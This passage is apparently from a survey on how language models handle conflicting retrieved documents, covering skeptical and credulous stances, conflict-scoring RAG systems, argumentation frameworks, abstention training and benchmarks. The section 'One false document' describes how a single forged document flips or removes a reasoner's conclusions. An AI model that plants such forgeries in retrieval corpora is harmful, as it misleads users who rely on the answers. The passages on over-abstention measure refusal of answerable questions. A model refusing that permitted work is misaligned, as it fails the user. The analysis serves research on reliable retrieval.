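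Suspicion can also reduce a model's accuracy on true claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models accurately report what a source claims. When Claude Sonnet reasoned step by step, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the claims in one group meant to be uncontroversial, because it also became suspicious of correct but counterintuitive claims.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested the effect of doubt expressed by the user instead of in the instructions. Simulated users expressed different degrees of skepticism about climate change, vaccines and evolution to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In single exchanges about climate change, none of the models retreated from the scientific consensus. Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus with a strongly skeptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen2.5 7B asserted it somewhat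 more but in a softer tone, and Mistral 7B hardly changed.

Less reassuringly, Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was skeptical. As the user grew more skeptical about climate change over five turns, its statements of established facts also weakened, though its rebuttals of myths became stronger. The five-turn test used few questions, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

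This is only indirect evidence about instructing a model to be skeptical. A user who says that climate change is overblown disputes a particular claim, which the model can defend, while an instruction to doubt everything gives it no such claim. Still, Cheon's results show that skepticism in a prompt can lead models to state true claims more weakly or more strongly, depending on the model and the topic.

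### Measuring the conflict first

A developer can also take part of the decision away from the model that writes the answer. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that measures how much the retrieved passages disagree and then selects one of three instructions: answer, explain the disagreement, or abstain.

A small model first reads each passage and gives every candidate answer an evidence score. Suppose the candidates are 1931 and 1934, and Document A scores 8 for 1931 and 0 for 1934. The system adds the number of candidates, 2, to the sum of these scores to get a total of 10. It then assigns 8/10 = 0.8 to 1931 and leaves 2/10 = 0.2 uncommitted. For Document B, it assigns 0.8 to 1934 and again leaves 0.2 uncommitted.

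To combine them, the system multiplies the two conflicting beliefs, which gives a conflict of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It counts 60% of that as uncertainty, along with the part that both documents left uncommitted:

*U* = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.64 ≈ 0.42

The system answers directly when *U* is below 0.35, explains the disagreement when *U* is from 0.35 up to 0.65, and abstains when *U* is 0.65 or higher. Here it would report both years. If both documents had given 1931, the conflict would be zero and *U* would be 0.04, so the system would answer 1931.

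The system combines passages one at a time, and with these formulas the order matters. If we add a reprint of Document A with the same scores and use the order A, B, reprint, *U* falls to 0.22 and the system answers 1931. In the order A, reprint, B, *U* is 0.47 and the system explains the disagreement. A skeptic would leave the year open in both cases. So the procedure can count a copy as new evidence, and it can bring back the order effects that models show on their own.

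It improved results on a set of questions with unreliable or contradictory passages. The comparison system, Corrective RAG, checks the quality of retrieved passages but doesn't measure conflict between them.

| Outcome | Plain RAG | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made an unsupported or contradicted claim | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Recognized the conflict without taking an overconfident side | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
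| Abstained | 5.2% | 25.1% | 39.2% |

Removing the step that selects an instruction raised the first figure to 54.1% and lowered the second to 29.8%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on that step. Some improvement on the second measure was likely, because it rewards exactly the behavior specified in the middle instruction. But on questions whose passages didn't conflict, the system abstained 5.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Corrective RAG, so it wasn't just refusing more often everywhere.

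It is still unclear which thresholds to use. Raising them to 0.50 and 0.80 should make the system answer more often, and abstentions did fall, to 28.4%, but unsupported claims also fell, to 32.1%.

### Letting a program select the arguments

In another approach, models identify the arguments and conflicts, and an ordinary program works out which arguments to accept. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) tested a fact-checking method of this kind in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. The method treats each retrieved passage as an argument. One model decides which passages contradict each other, and another scores their credibility. When two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. The program then computes Dung's grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable arguments.

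Suppose the system finds three passages about the bridge:

- *a*: Document A says that it opened in 1931 (credibility 0.5).
- *b*: Document B says that it opened in 1934 (credibility 0.7).
- *c*: A correction notice says that the year in Document B is a misprint (credibility 0.9).

Here *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. The program starts with an empty set and adds *c*, which nothing attacks. It then adds *a*, because *c* attacks the only argument against it. It can't add *b*, so it stops at {*a*, *c*}, and the accepted year is 1931.

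The program makes no mistakes in this calculation, but its result depends on what the models supply. If the first model overlooks the conflict between *b* and *c*, nothing attacks *b*, and the program accepts 1934. It also accepts 1934 if the second model gives *b* a credibility of 0.95, because *b* then attacks both of the others.

The method also handles ties in credibility badly. Suppose there is no correction notice and Documents A and B both score 0.6. In Dung's framework they would normally attack each other, and the grounded extension would contain neither. But in this method a tie produces no attack, so the supposedly cautious program accepts both passages even though they contradict each other. Ties are the cases in which a skeptical reasoner and a credulous one would differ.

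When no conflicting passages are tied in credibility, choosing a cautious standard makes no difference. Every attack goes from a more credible passage to a less credible one, so attacks can't form a loop. A finite framework without loops has only one preferred extension, which is also the grounded one. Skeptical and credulous standards therefore accept the same passages, and the credibility scores determine which of the conflicting passages those are.

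A language model still gives the final answer. It receives all the passages, including the rejected ones, along with the credibility scores and a list of the accepted passages. In one case, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A headline said it had, but the article below it attributed the injury to a tear caused by vomiting. The credibility model scored the article's text above the headline, the program rejected the headline, and the final model correctly answered no, whereas it had answered yes without this procedure.

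Such successes didn't raise overall accuracy much. With ten passages per question, the program accepted every passage in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the list usually gave the final model nothing to use. Han and colleagues got more consistent results by using the method only when the program rejected at least one passage, which raised accuracy over ordinary RAG by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. On the dataset with the most rejections, giving the final model both the scores and the list raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%, but giving it the list alone lowered accuracy to 76.7%.

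### Softer wording, same answers

A prompt that asks for balance may change a model's wording without changing its stance. Suppose a model first writes "The bridge opened in 1931," and after such a prompt writes "The bridge appears to have opened in 1931, although accounts may differ." It still gives 1931 and not 1934, so it may have the same single-reading stance as before. The softer sentence is also not necessarily better. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that a qualification can correct an overclaim but can also introduce a doubt that isn't in the source.

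The query set can distinguish these possibilities. The table shows how a model that originally chose the 1931 reading might answer after the new prompt.

| Question | Before | Only the wording changed | Became skeptical | Doubts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931? | yes | probably yes | ? | ? |
| Opened in 1934? | no | probably not | ? | ? |
| Opened in both years? | no | probably not | no | ? |
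| Opened in 1931 or in 1934? | yes | probably yes | yes | ? |
| Listed? | yes | probably yes | yes | ? |
| Made of iron? | yes | probably yes | yes | ? |
| Charges a toll? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

("?" stands for "cannot be determined".)

The first two questions show whether the model has stopped choosing a year. They don't distinguish skepticism from blanket doubt, because both lead to the answer "cannot be determined". To tell them apart, a tester needs the questions about iron, about listing, and about the two years together, which a skeptical model can still answer. If a prompt raises the abstention rate on contested years from 20% to 80% but also stops the model from saying that the bridge is iron, it hasn't made the model skeptical.

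## Can training change the stance?

Training can make a model abstain more often or adopt a document's claims less readily. But no published study seems to have trained a model to be skeptical or credulous and then checked the result with a query set.

### What ordinary post-training does

A language model first learns to predict text, and *post-training* then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, including Llama and Qwen models from before and after post-training, on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics.

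Each question appeared in 13 versions. One had no assertion about the answer, and four had a single right or wrong assertion, either from the user ("The answer is bank, I assume") or from documents ("The answer is bank, documents say"). The other eight paired a user assertion with a document assertion, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders.

The researchers estimated how much a correct assertion multiplied the odds of a right answer, then divided the estimate for assertions from users by the estimate for assertions from documents. A ratio below 1 means that a correct assertion helped more when it came from a document. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. Post-training lowered the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 for the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 for the Qwen models.

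The ratio can fall even when documents lose influence. On the mathematics questions, before post-training, a correct document assertion multiplied Llama 3 70B's odds of a right answer by 53, and a correct user assertion multiplied them by 43. After post-training, the multipliers were 6.0 and 4.1, so documents lost influence and users lost slightly more. This fits earlier research, cited in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which found that training on instructions can make models rely less on the text in their prompts when it conflicts with what they know. For Qwen3 8B on common-sense questions, however, the multiplier for documents rose from 10.5 to 17.1, or to 22.5 with extended reasoning.

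The preference for documents also nearly vanished when the assertions restated details of the question instead of just naming an answer.

Most of the 27 models adopted assertions fairly indiscriminately. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted a correct assertion 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the source, but they kept a correct answer against a wrong assertion only 31% to 41% of the time.

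Li, Chu and colleagues then tried to improve this by *fine-tuning* two models, which means training them further on a set of examples. "Standard" training used only questions without assertions, while "mixed" training used all 13 versions.

| Model and training | Kept its right answer against a wrong assertion | Adopted a right assertion when its own answer was wrong | Accuracy when user and document disagreed |
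|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 25% | 86% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 38% | 79% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed | 59% | 65% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 18% | 92% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, standard | 31% | 88% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, mixed | 67% | 65% | 73.7% |

Mixed training made both models more resistant to false assertions, but also to true ones. When every assertion was correct, Qwen's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 89.6%. But both models also got better at telling true assertions from false ones. If a model adopted both kinds equally often, its percentages in the first two columns could add up to no more than 100. Qwen's total rose from 110 to 132 and Llama's from 111 to 124.

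This trained the models to rank claims. Every question had one right answer and no option to abstain, so the models got no training in leaving a question open.

### Teaching an acceptance rule

In *Argumentation Computation with Large Language Models*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models to work out which arguments a formal rule accepts. The models received Dung's argumentation frameworks and learned to label each argument accepted, rejected or undecided. For the grounded extension, this means accepting its members, rejecting the arguments they attack and leaving the rest undecided. For example, two dates that attack each other both stay undecided when no other argument settles the matter.

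The training set had 60,000 examples. Models trained on both the answers and explanations of how to find the labels generalized better to larger frameworks than models trained on the answers alone. The work later appeared in *Neurocomputing* (2026) as *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*. Its tests include both credulous and skeptical acceptance, so models learn to compute either standard but are given no reason to prefer one. They also start with a complete list of attacks, whereas a model reading the bridge documents would first have to notice that the two dates conflict.

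Deveci and colleagues used *reinforcement learning* to train Qwen3.5 4B on their ArgGYM problems. The model attempted each problem several times, a program scored the attempts, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. A completely correct answer earned one point, and some failed answers on four of the 12 tasks earned partial credit. The next table shows how many held-out problems the model solved.

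| Held-out problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Six construction tasks | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Six analysis tasks | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Three complexity levels above those in training | 6.2% | 38.4% |

In a construction task, the model changes the evidence or the rules to produce a requested outcome. In the bridge example, it might invent a correction notice that makes 1931 the best-supported answer. In most analysis tasks, the model works out what the existing evidence supports. The stances concern analysis, where the gain was only 10 points.

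The training had little effect on tests in ordinary language. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on BoardgameQA and 1.4 on LogicNMR, two tests that state their rules explicitly and on which the model already scored above 92%. It didn't change on DEFREASING or Belief-R. On LogicBench's yes/no questions, it fell by 2.0 points for reasoning with exceptions and by 6.3 for deciding which rule takes priority. These results come from one training run on one small model.

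Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen an answer the model never gives. On one type of ArgGYM problem, only 1 of 2,480 training attempts earned a reward, and the trained model never solved that type in the tests.

Rewarding skeptical answers could fail to make a model more skeptical if it almost never gives them. When Schuster and colleagues gave OLMo-2 32B two conflicting tables without sources, its probability of choosing "Can't be answered" was 0.2%. If it attempted each such question 16 times, it would choose that answer at least once on only about 3% of questions (1 − 0.998¹⁶). On the rest, there would be no skeptical answer to reward. A developer would probably have to fine-tune the model on examples of skeptical answers first.

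### Learning when not to answer

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards only a correct final answer, and it can make models less willing to abstain. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a model abstains on unanswerable questions and falls when it abstains on answerable ones. When models were not prompted to abstain, reinforcement learning lowered the score by 14.9 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 1.2 to 2.6 points for models with 4 to 14 billion.

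The researchers added a stage of training before the mathematics training. The model reads a problem, its correct answer and two attempted solutions, and learns to explain which solution is more trustworthy, or why both are good or both are bad. A much larger model supplied the judgments by assessing each pair eight times, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least five judgments agreed. This stage does not reward abstaining, and the later reinforcement learning still rewards correct answers. Even so, the extra stage reduced the loss in the smallest model to 4.9 points and nearly eliminated it in the others.

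The researchers also tested 4-billion-parameter models on 458 questions with retrieved documents, although none of the training had used retrieved documents. The models were supposed to answer if the sources agreed or if one was merely outdated, and to abstain if the sources conflicted without a consensus. The table shows average success over eight attempts.

| Training | Sources agree | Outdated source | No consensus |
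|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 68.4% | 51.2% | 42.1% |
| Mathematics | 76.7% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Mathematics, then rewards for abstaining | 75.5% | 57.5% | 39.0% |
| Comparing solutions, then mathematics | 80.4% | 61.5% | 35.1% |

Ordinary mathematics training made the model better at answering but worse at abstaining when the sources had no consensus. Adding the comparison stage improved both results, but the model still abstained on fewer no-consensus questions than the base model did. Li, Zhou and colleagues put more weight on the finding that at least one of the eight attempts was correct for 67.8% of these questions. Compared with the average of 35.1%, this mainly shows that the model was inconsistent, often abstaining in one attempt and taking a side in the next.

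Training directly on abstention left the model less accurate on answerable questions than training on comparisons did. When the researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included about 23,000 unanswerable problems, it got a better F1 score than the model trained on comparisons, but it answered only 76.7% of answerable questions correctly, while the comparison-trained model answered 85.2%. With a prompt to abstain when appropriate, the two models answered 68.1% and 84.0% correctly.

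Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, tried to avoid this cost by training on matched versions of each question. Suppose Document A has the right year for the bridge and Document B is a distractor, a related document that doesn't support the right answer. The targets would be:

- Document A alone: "1931"
- Documents A and B: "1931"
- Document B alone: "Insufficient information."

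The table compares this method with several alternatives, all using Qwen3 8B.

| Training | Correct when the right support was present | Answered when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| None, but prompted to abstain | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Answers only | 66.1% | 100% |
| Abstention only | 0% | 0% |
| Answers, plus abstention on unrelated documents | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Answers, plus abstention on related documents (full method) | 66.1% | 0% |

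The model learned to abstain without a measurable loss of accuracy on answerable questions, and the method worked equally well on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. But when the prompt contains both documents, the method trains the model to take a side rather than to be skeptical, because Li, Guo and colleagues hold that disagreement alone is no reason to refuse.

The target for Document B alone is harder to justify. If B says that the bridge opened in 1934, nothing in the prompt contradicts it, so even a skeptic working only from the prompt would accept 1934. The model could know that B is wrong only from memory or from some clue in the text. If B only describes repairs to the bridge, abstaining is correct under every stance. Many distractors may be like this, because the method requires only that they be related to the question. The model may therefore have learned mostly to recognize documents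 that contain no answer.

The behavior the model learned was also narrow. It still abstained almost every time the support was missing when the documents came from a different search method. But it answered 83% of the time when the prompt contained only one of several documents needed for the answer, and 77% of the time on another test with new wordings for insufficient evidence.

### How the reward defines the stance

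Suppose a developer trains a model on Documents A, B and C, asks each question separately, and knows that the bridge opened in 1931. The next table shows which answers would earn the most points under four rules.

| Rule for earning a point | Opened in 1931? | Opened in 1934? | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | yes | no | yes |
| Say "?" whenever any documents disagree | ? | ? | ? |
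| Say "yes" if a document states the claim, otherwise "?" | yes | yes | ? |
| Say what follows on every reading, otherwise "?" | ? | ? | yes |

("?" stands for "cannot be determined".)

Rewarding a model only for the true answer encourages it to choose a side. If it can't tell which of two years is right, guessing still earns half a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

Rewarding a model for abstaining whenever documents disagree teaches it to withhold answers. It would lose points for saying that the bridge is listed, or even that it is iron, because the rule applies to any disagreement between the documents, regardless of which claim the question is about.

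Rewarding a model for fidelity to any one document favors credulity toward the documents. A grader like FactScore would have this effect if a developer used it as a reward. This is only part of the credulous stance, because a fully credulous model would also accept that the bridge is listed.

A developer can also make wrong answers costly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *λ* points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

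*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*)

which is more than zero when

*p* > *λ* / (1 + *λ*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, that chance must be above 50%. With a penalty of 3 it must be above 75%, and with a penalty of 9, above 90%.

If Documents A and B are equally reliable and one of them must be right, each year has a probability of 50%. With a penalty of 3, naming a year would earn 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1 on average, so the model should abstain. It should still say that the bridge is listed, because that is true whichever year is right. These answers would match the skeptical ones, even though the reward doesn't depend on readings. But if Document A is right with a probability of 80%, answering 1931 earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average, which beats abstaining. A skeptic that didn't rank its sources would still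 leave the year open. The penalty therefore teaches the model to act on probabilities, which produces skeptical answers only when the evidence is close to balanced.

Awarding points for abstaining raises the threshold further. If abstaining earns *r* points, answering is better only when *p* > (*λ* + *r*) / (1 + *λ*). If abstaining earns as much as a right answer (*r* = 1), answering is never better than abstaining.

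*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment that used penalties for wrong answers to train Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With higher penalties, the model gave fewer wrong answers, and the answers it did give were more accurate. Stating the penalty only in the prompt worked poorly. Even at a penalty of 100, where a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, the leading models of the time rarely abstained on school mathematics problems and gave many wrong answers. The puzzles didn't involve conflicting documents, though.

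A model that abstains can also help the user find the answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training a small model to decline an unanswerable question and then name the missing information or ask for clarification. In the bridge example, such a model could say that the documents give two different years and ask whether the user has the completion certificate.

### Would a trained stance carry over to new conflicts?

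The comparison training comes closest to testing whether training can change the stance, because the models learned from mathematics and were then tested on conflicting documents. But the test included only one question about each conflict, so it can't identify a stance. ArgGYM does test skeptical and credulous acceptance, but its prompts specify which one the model should use.

To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model on conflicts between equally reliable documents that give different dates, rewarding skeptical answers in one copy and credulous answers in the other. They would then remove any instruction about how to handle conflicts and run a full query set on kinds of conflict absent from the training data. These could include a document that contradicts the model's memory, or a three-way clash like the one about Victor the teaching assistant.

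The floating conclusions would help show whether the first copy had learned the skeptical rule or only to abstain whenever it notices a disagreement.

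## Which stance should a model take?

A developer who could train either stance into a model would still have to choose between them. Touretzky and colleagues faced this choice in 1987 with their networks of categories. They compared systems that drew different conclusions from the same network, though all seemed sound and intuitively appealing, and concluded that there may be no single best approach.

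They expected skeptical systems to be simpler and faster, since a skeptical system builds only one set of conclusions. This applies to their own kind of skeptic, but one that checks every reading can have more work to do than a credulous reasoner, as in the database case. A credulous system has the advantage of letting users compare its readings. Under either policy, the system has to recognize the ambiguity. Programs that followed the shortest chain of categories either picked an answer about Nixon arbitrarily or reported that he both was and wasn't a pacifist.

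The better stance may also depend on how readily a system settles conflicts by letting specific rules override general ones. Suppose that men typically drink beer, that marines and chaplains are typically men, that chaplains typically don't drink beer, and that George is a marine chaplain. A permissive system lets the rule about chaplains override the rule about men, and concludes that George doesn't drink beer. A strict system leaves the question open, because George might drink beer like other marines. Touretzky and colleagues note that the permissive approach lets a skeptical reasoner reach conclusions it would otherwise miss. A credulous reasoner may do better with the strict approach, since it can keep both possibilities.

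### What each stance costs

Suppose ten independent sources report whether the bridge can carry a 40-ton truck, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. All ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In nearly all the remaining cases the sources disagree, so the bridge can carry the truck on one reading and can't on another.

| Policy | Accepts the true answer | Accepts the false answer |
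|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 59.9% | almost never |
| Credulous | almost always | 40.1% |
| Single-reading, chosen at random | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| Majority, no answer if tied | 99.994% | 0.0003% |

The skeptic gives no answer 40% of the time, and in those same cases the credulous reasoner accepts a falsehood along with the truth. The majority fails only if at least five sources are wrong:

*P*(five or more wrong) = Σₖ₌₅¹⁰ C(10, *k*) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00006

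That is about 6 cases in 100,000, and nearly all of them are ties.

The strict skeptic does worse as the evidence grows. With 50 such sources, all of them would agree on the right answer only 8% of the time, while the majority would be right even more often.

The majority's advantage depends on the sources being independent. If all ten sources had copied one report, they would never disagree, and every policy in the table would accept a false answer 5% of the time. Skepticism would not help, because it applies only when sources conflict.

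Counting sources is also a poor way to weigh them when they differ in quality. A source that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 19 (0.95/0.05), and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). At least eight independent weaker sources would have to agree to outweigh one stronger source, because seven multiply the odds by about 17 (1.5⁷) and eight by about 26 (1.5⁸).

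### One false document

Both stances are easy to attack with a single forged document. If ten accurate documents say that the bridge can't carry the truck and someone adds a forged one saying that it can, the skeptical reasoner will no longer draw a conclusion either way, and the credulous reasoner will accept the forged claim. Adding a thousand more accurate documents wouldn't help either of them, because one reading would still contain the forgery.

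A forgery can also remove conclusions that it doesn't mention. In the original bridge example, the skeptic accepts that the bridge is listed, because it opened before 1940 on both readings. A forged document that gives 1950 as the opening year adds a third reading, on which the listing rule doesn't apply. The skeptic then has to withdraw the conclusion that the bridge is listed, though it can still accept that the bridge is iron.

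Weighing makes this attack harder, but only if the model can detect copies and weak sources, because a forger who can post one false document can usually post twenty. Ranking the sources before building the readings protects all three stances, unless the forgery looks like the best source.

### Horty's inheritance

A skeptic also has to decide whether to accept floating conclusions. Horty argues that a claim can follow on every reading and still not deserve belief. In his example, his parents have half a million dollars each and will both die within a month. He can reserve a yacht with a large deposit, but he'll lose the deposit unless he inherits at least half a million dollars in time to pay the balance. His brother and sister have talked to the parents about their wills, and neither sibling has ever made a mistake about anything. Both now write to him:

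- His brother writes that Father is leaving his money to the brother, but Mother is leaving hers to Horty.
- His sister writes that Mother is leaving her money to the sister, but Father is leaving his to Horty.

Because the letters contradict each other, there are two readings. Horty gets half a million dollars under both, so an ordinary skeptic would pay the deposit.

Horty wouldn't, because at least one of these very reliable siblings must be wrong, and he finds it easy to imagine that both are. Father may be leaving his money to the brother and Mother hers to the sister, in which case Horty gets nothing. Each letter is evidence that he will inherit, but it also weakens the evidence from the other letter.

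To test this intuition, he takes away the sister's letter. With only the brother's letter, nothing opposes the claim that he will inherit, and he thinks accepting it is reasonable. If the sister's letter then arrives and ought to make him any less confident, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on the same argument in every reading, and a skeptic could reasonably accept only the more secure kind.

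The usual defense of floating conclusions is reasoning by cases: the claim is true whichever of the two readings is right. Horty points out that this works only if one of them is right, and he sees no reason for a skeptic to assume so. For example, one spy might report that the enemy's main force retreated through the mountains and sent a decoy along the river, while another reports the reverse. Both may have seen decoys, with the main force still in its old position.

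Horty also considers two objections to the example. One is that each letter really contains two claims. Splitting them gives four readings, including one in which he inherits nothing, so the floating conclusion disappears without any change to the logic. Horty calls this move wishful formalization.

The other objection concerns stakes. If the deposit were one dollar, many people would pay it on the basis of the same two letters. Horty replies that accounting for this would require a different kind of logic, which would grade conclusions by how well the evidence supports them instead of sorting them into those that follow and those that don't. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) addresses that problem by examining how to combine arguments of different strengths for and against a belief.

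### Prakken's reply

Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, agrees with Horty about the spies but disagrees with the lesson Horty draws from them. His counterexample is Brygt Rykkje, a man born in Holland with a Norwegian name. The birthplace suggests that Rykkje is Dutch and the name suggests that he is Norwegian, but people of either nationality tend to like ice skating, so it seems fine to conclude that he likes ice skating. The two generalizations are statistical, and a conflict over one man doesn't cast doubt on either.

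Witnesses are different. If John says that the suspect stabbed the victim and Bob says that the suspect shot the victim, the disagreement is a reason to distrust both. Prakken proposes writing that reason down as a rule:

- *r*₁: If a witness says *p*, that is a reason to believe *p*.
- *r*₂: If another witness says something incompatible with *p*, that is a reason not to apply *r*₁ to the first witness.

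Here *r*₂ applies to both John and Bob and blocks their testimonies, so no argument remains that the suspect killed the victim. The logic can still accept floating conclusions in general, and the extra rule removes the bad ones. In the inheritance case, Prakken suspects that readers silently add a similar assumption, that people are no longer trustworthy about their intentions once they have told different people different things.

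This reply moves the difficulty instead of removing it, since somebody has to know when to add the rule. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, make that objection themselves. They went through ten examples and asked people, mostly academics and without a formal survey, which conclusions they would accept. They propose accepting a floating conclusion by default and rejecting it for either of two reasons:

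- *A compromise is possible, and the conclusion fails on it.* If Anna says that a cup is red and Ben says that it is yellow, it may be orange. So it doesn't follow that the cup has a primary color, though it does follow that its color has a longer wavelength than blue.
- *The conflict discredits the sources*, as with the two murder witnesses.

Horty himself later considered a similar position, on which floating conclusions are generally acceptable but special features of cases like the yacht block them.

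The proposal distinguishes two conclusions about the bridge that the skeptical stance treats alike. If the documents give 1931 and 1934 as the opening year, the true year might be 1932. The bridge would then still be listed, but it would be false that it opened in 1931 or 1934. So a cautious model has a better reason to accept that the bridge is listed than that it opened in one of those two years, unless the disagreement suggests that both documents are worthless.

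### When a second letter lowers confidence

A calculation shows when Horty's intuition holds. Assume that before any letters arrive, four outcomes are equally likely: Horty inherits from both parents, only from his mother, only from his father, or from neither. Each sibling is right with probability 0.95 and, when wrong, is equally likely to report any of the other three outcomes.

If the siblings' errors are independent, the brother's letter alone makes the probability of an inheritance 98.3%, and the sister's conflicting letter raises it to 99.1%. One of them has made a mistake, but Horty gets nothing only if both are mistaken.

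If there is also a 5% chance of a shared failure that makes both letters uninformative, such as the parents lying to everyone, the brother's letter alone gives a 97.2% probability of an inheritance. The letters are much more likely to conflict if there has been a shared failure, so a conflict raises the probability of such a failure from 5% to 29%, and the probability of an inheritance falls to 92.1%.

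So the second letter can raise or lower confidence, depending on how strongly a disagreement points to a common failure. This supports Schuster, Broersen and Prakken's treatment of discredited sources, and suggests that no rule based only on the structure of the readings could get every case right. The decision to act also depends on the stakes. At 92.1% confidence, paying the deposit makes sense unless losing it would be at least about 12 times as bad as getting the yacht would be good.

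### Matching the stance to the decision

Since the costs differ, the best policy depends on what the user will do with the answer.

A credulous policy works well for listing possibilities or hazards. If the bridge can't carry the truck, a reasoner that reports every danger mentioned by any of the ten sources will miss this one only if all ten are wrong. It will also raise a false alarm in 40% of the cases in which the bridge is strong enough, which is acceptable if someone can easily check the warnings.

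Before an irreversible action, such as driving the truck across, it makes sense to be skeptical about the claim that the action is safe. The driver crosses only if "the bridge can carry the truck" follows on every reading. If every reading settles whether the bridge can carry the truck, this gives the same result as being credulous about the danger. A single system can therefore be credulous about hazards and skeptical about safety without contradiction, so which stance a model should take overall may be slightly the wrong question.

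But skepticism can also cause harm. If the truck is carrying medicine, refusing to cross a sound bridge 40% of the time could be worse than the risk of an accident. Skepticism makes sense when waiting does little harm compared with a mistake. Waiting also gives the reasoner time to look for more evidence. Prakken remarks that a judge who hears one witness describe a stabbing and another a shooting would put off deciding and ask whether they had heard any sound.

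Planning usually requires a single reading of the evidence. A town planning the bridge's centenary can't print 1931 on the plaque and schedule the celebration for 2034. It should choose the better-supported year, base the whole plan on it, and record the assumption so that the plan can change if a better document turns up.

Weighing the evidence does better than any of the three stances when the sources' reliability is known and their errors are roughly independent. Even then, the standard of proof can vary. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken describe a man caught by police with stolen jewelry, who says he bought it. Stealing it and buying stolen goods are both crimes. German law allows a court to convict him of the lesser crime, but Dutch law requires evidence of which crime he committed. Courts in the two countries could therefore assign the same probabilities and still differ on whether to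 punish him on a floating conclusion.

### Different conflicts, different responses

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to search results in *DRAGged into Conflicts*. They argue that the right response depends on why the sources disagree, and their benchmark, CONFLICTS, assigns an expected response to each of five categories.

| Category | Questions | Example | Expected response |
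|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarize the sides neutrally |
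| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the most recent answer |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the inaccurate source |

The 458 questions come from earlier datasets, including QACC and ConflictingQA, and have 9.2 search results each on average. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labeled every question independently and then resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result.

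None of the three stances fits every case in the table. For outdated information and misinformation, the model is supposed to rank the sources and answer from the reading that remains. For conflicting opinions, it should disclose the dispute and take no side, which is close to skepticism. Complementary answers are compatible, so every stance would accept all of them.

A model can also fail while giving the correct answer. One reply to the *Prison Break* question gave the correct premiere date, April 4, 2017, but also gave May 30 as the release date. Cattan and colleagues count this as a failure because it is an attempt to reconcile an accurate source with an inaccurate one.

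The six model setups tested were all from 2025 or earlier. With an ordinary prompt, between 59% and 68% of their responses were of the expected kind. The next table shows the results by category for the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning.

| Category | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the category first | Model receives the correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
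| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

The model had by far the most trouble with conflicting opinions, and having it name the category first doubled its score on them. This slightly lowered its score on questions without a conflict, where its typical mistake was to hedge. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human judgments on 89 of 100 test cases, so small differences in the table mean little. The benchmark also has only five cases of misinformation, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how models handle false documents.

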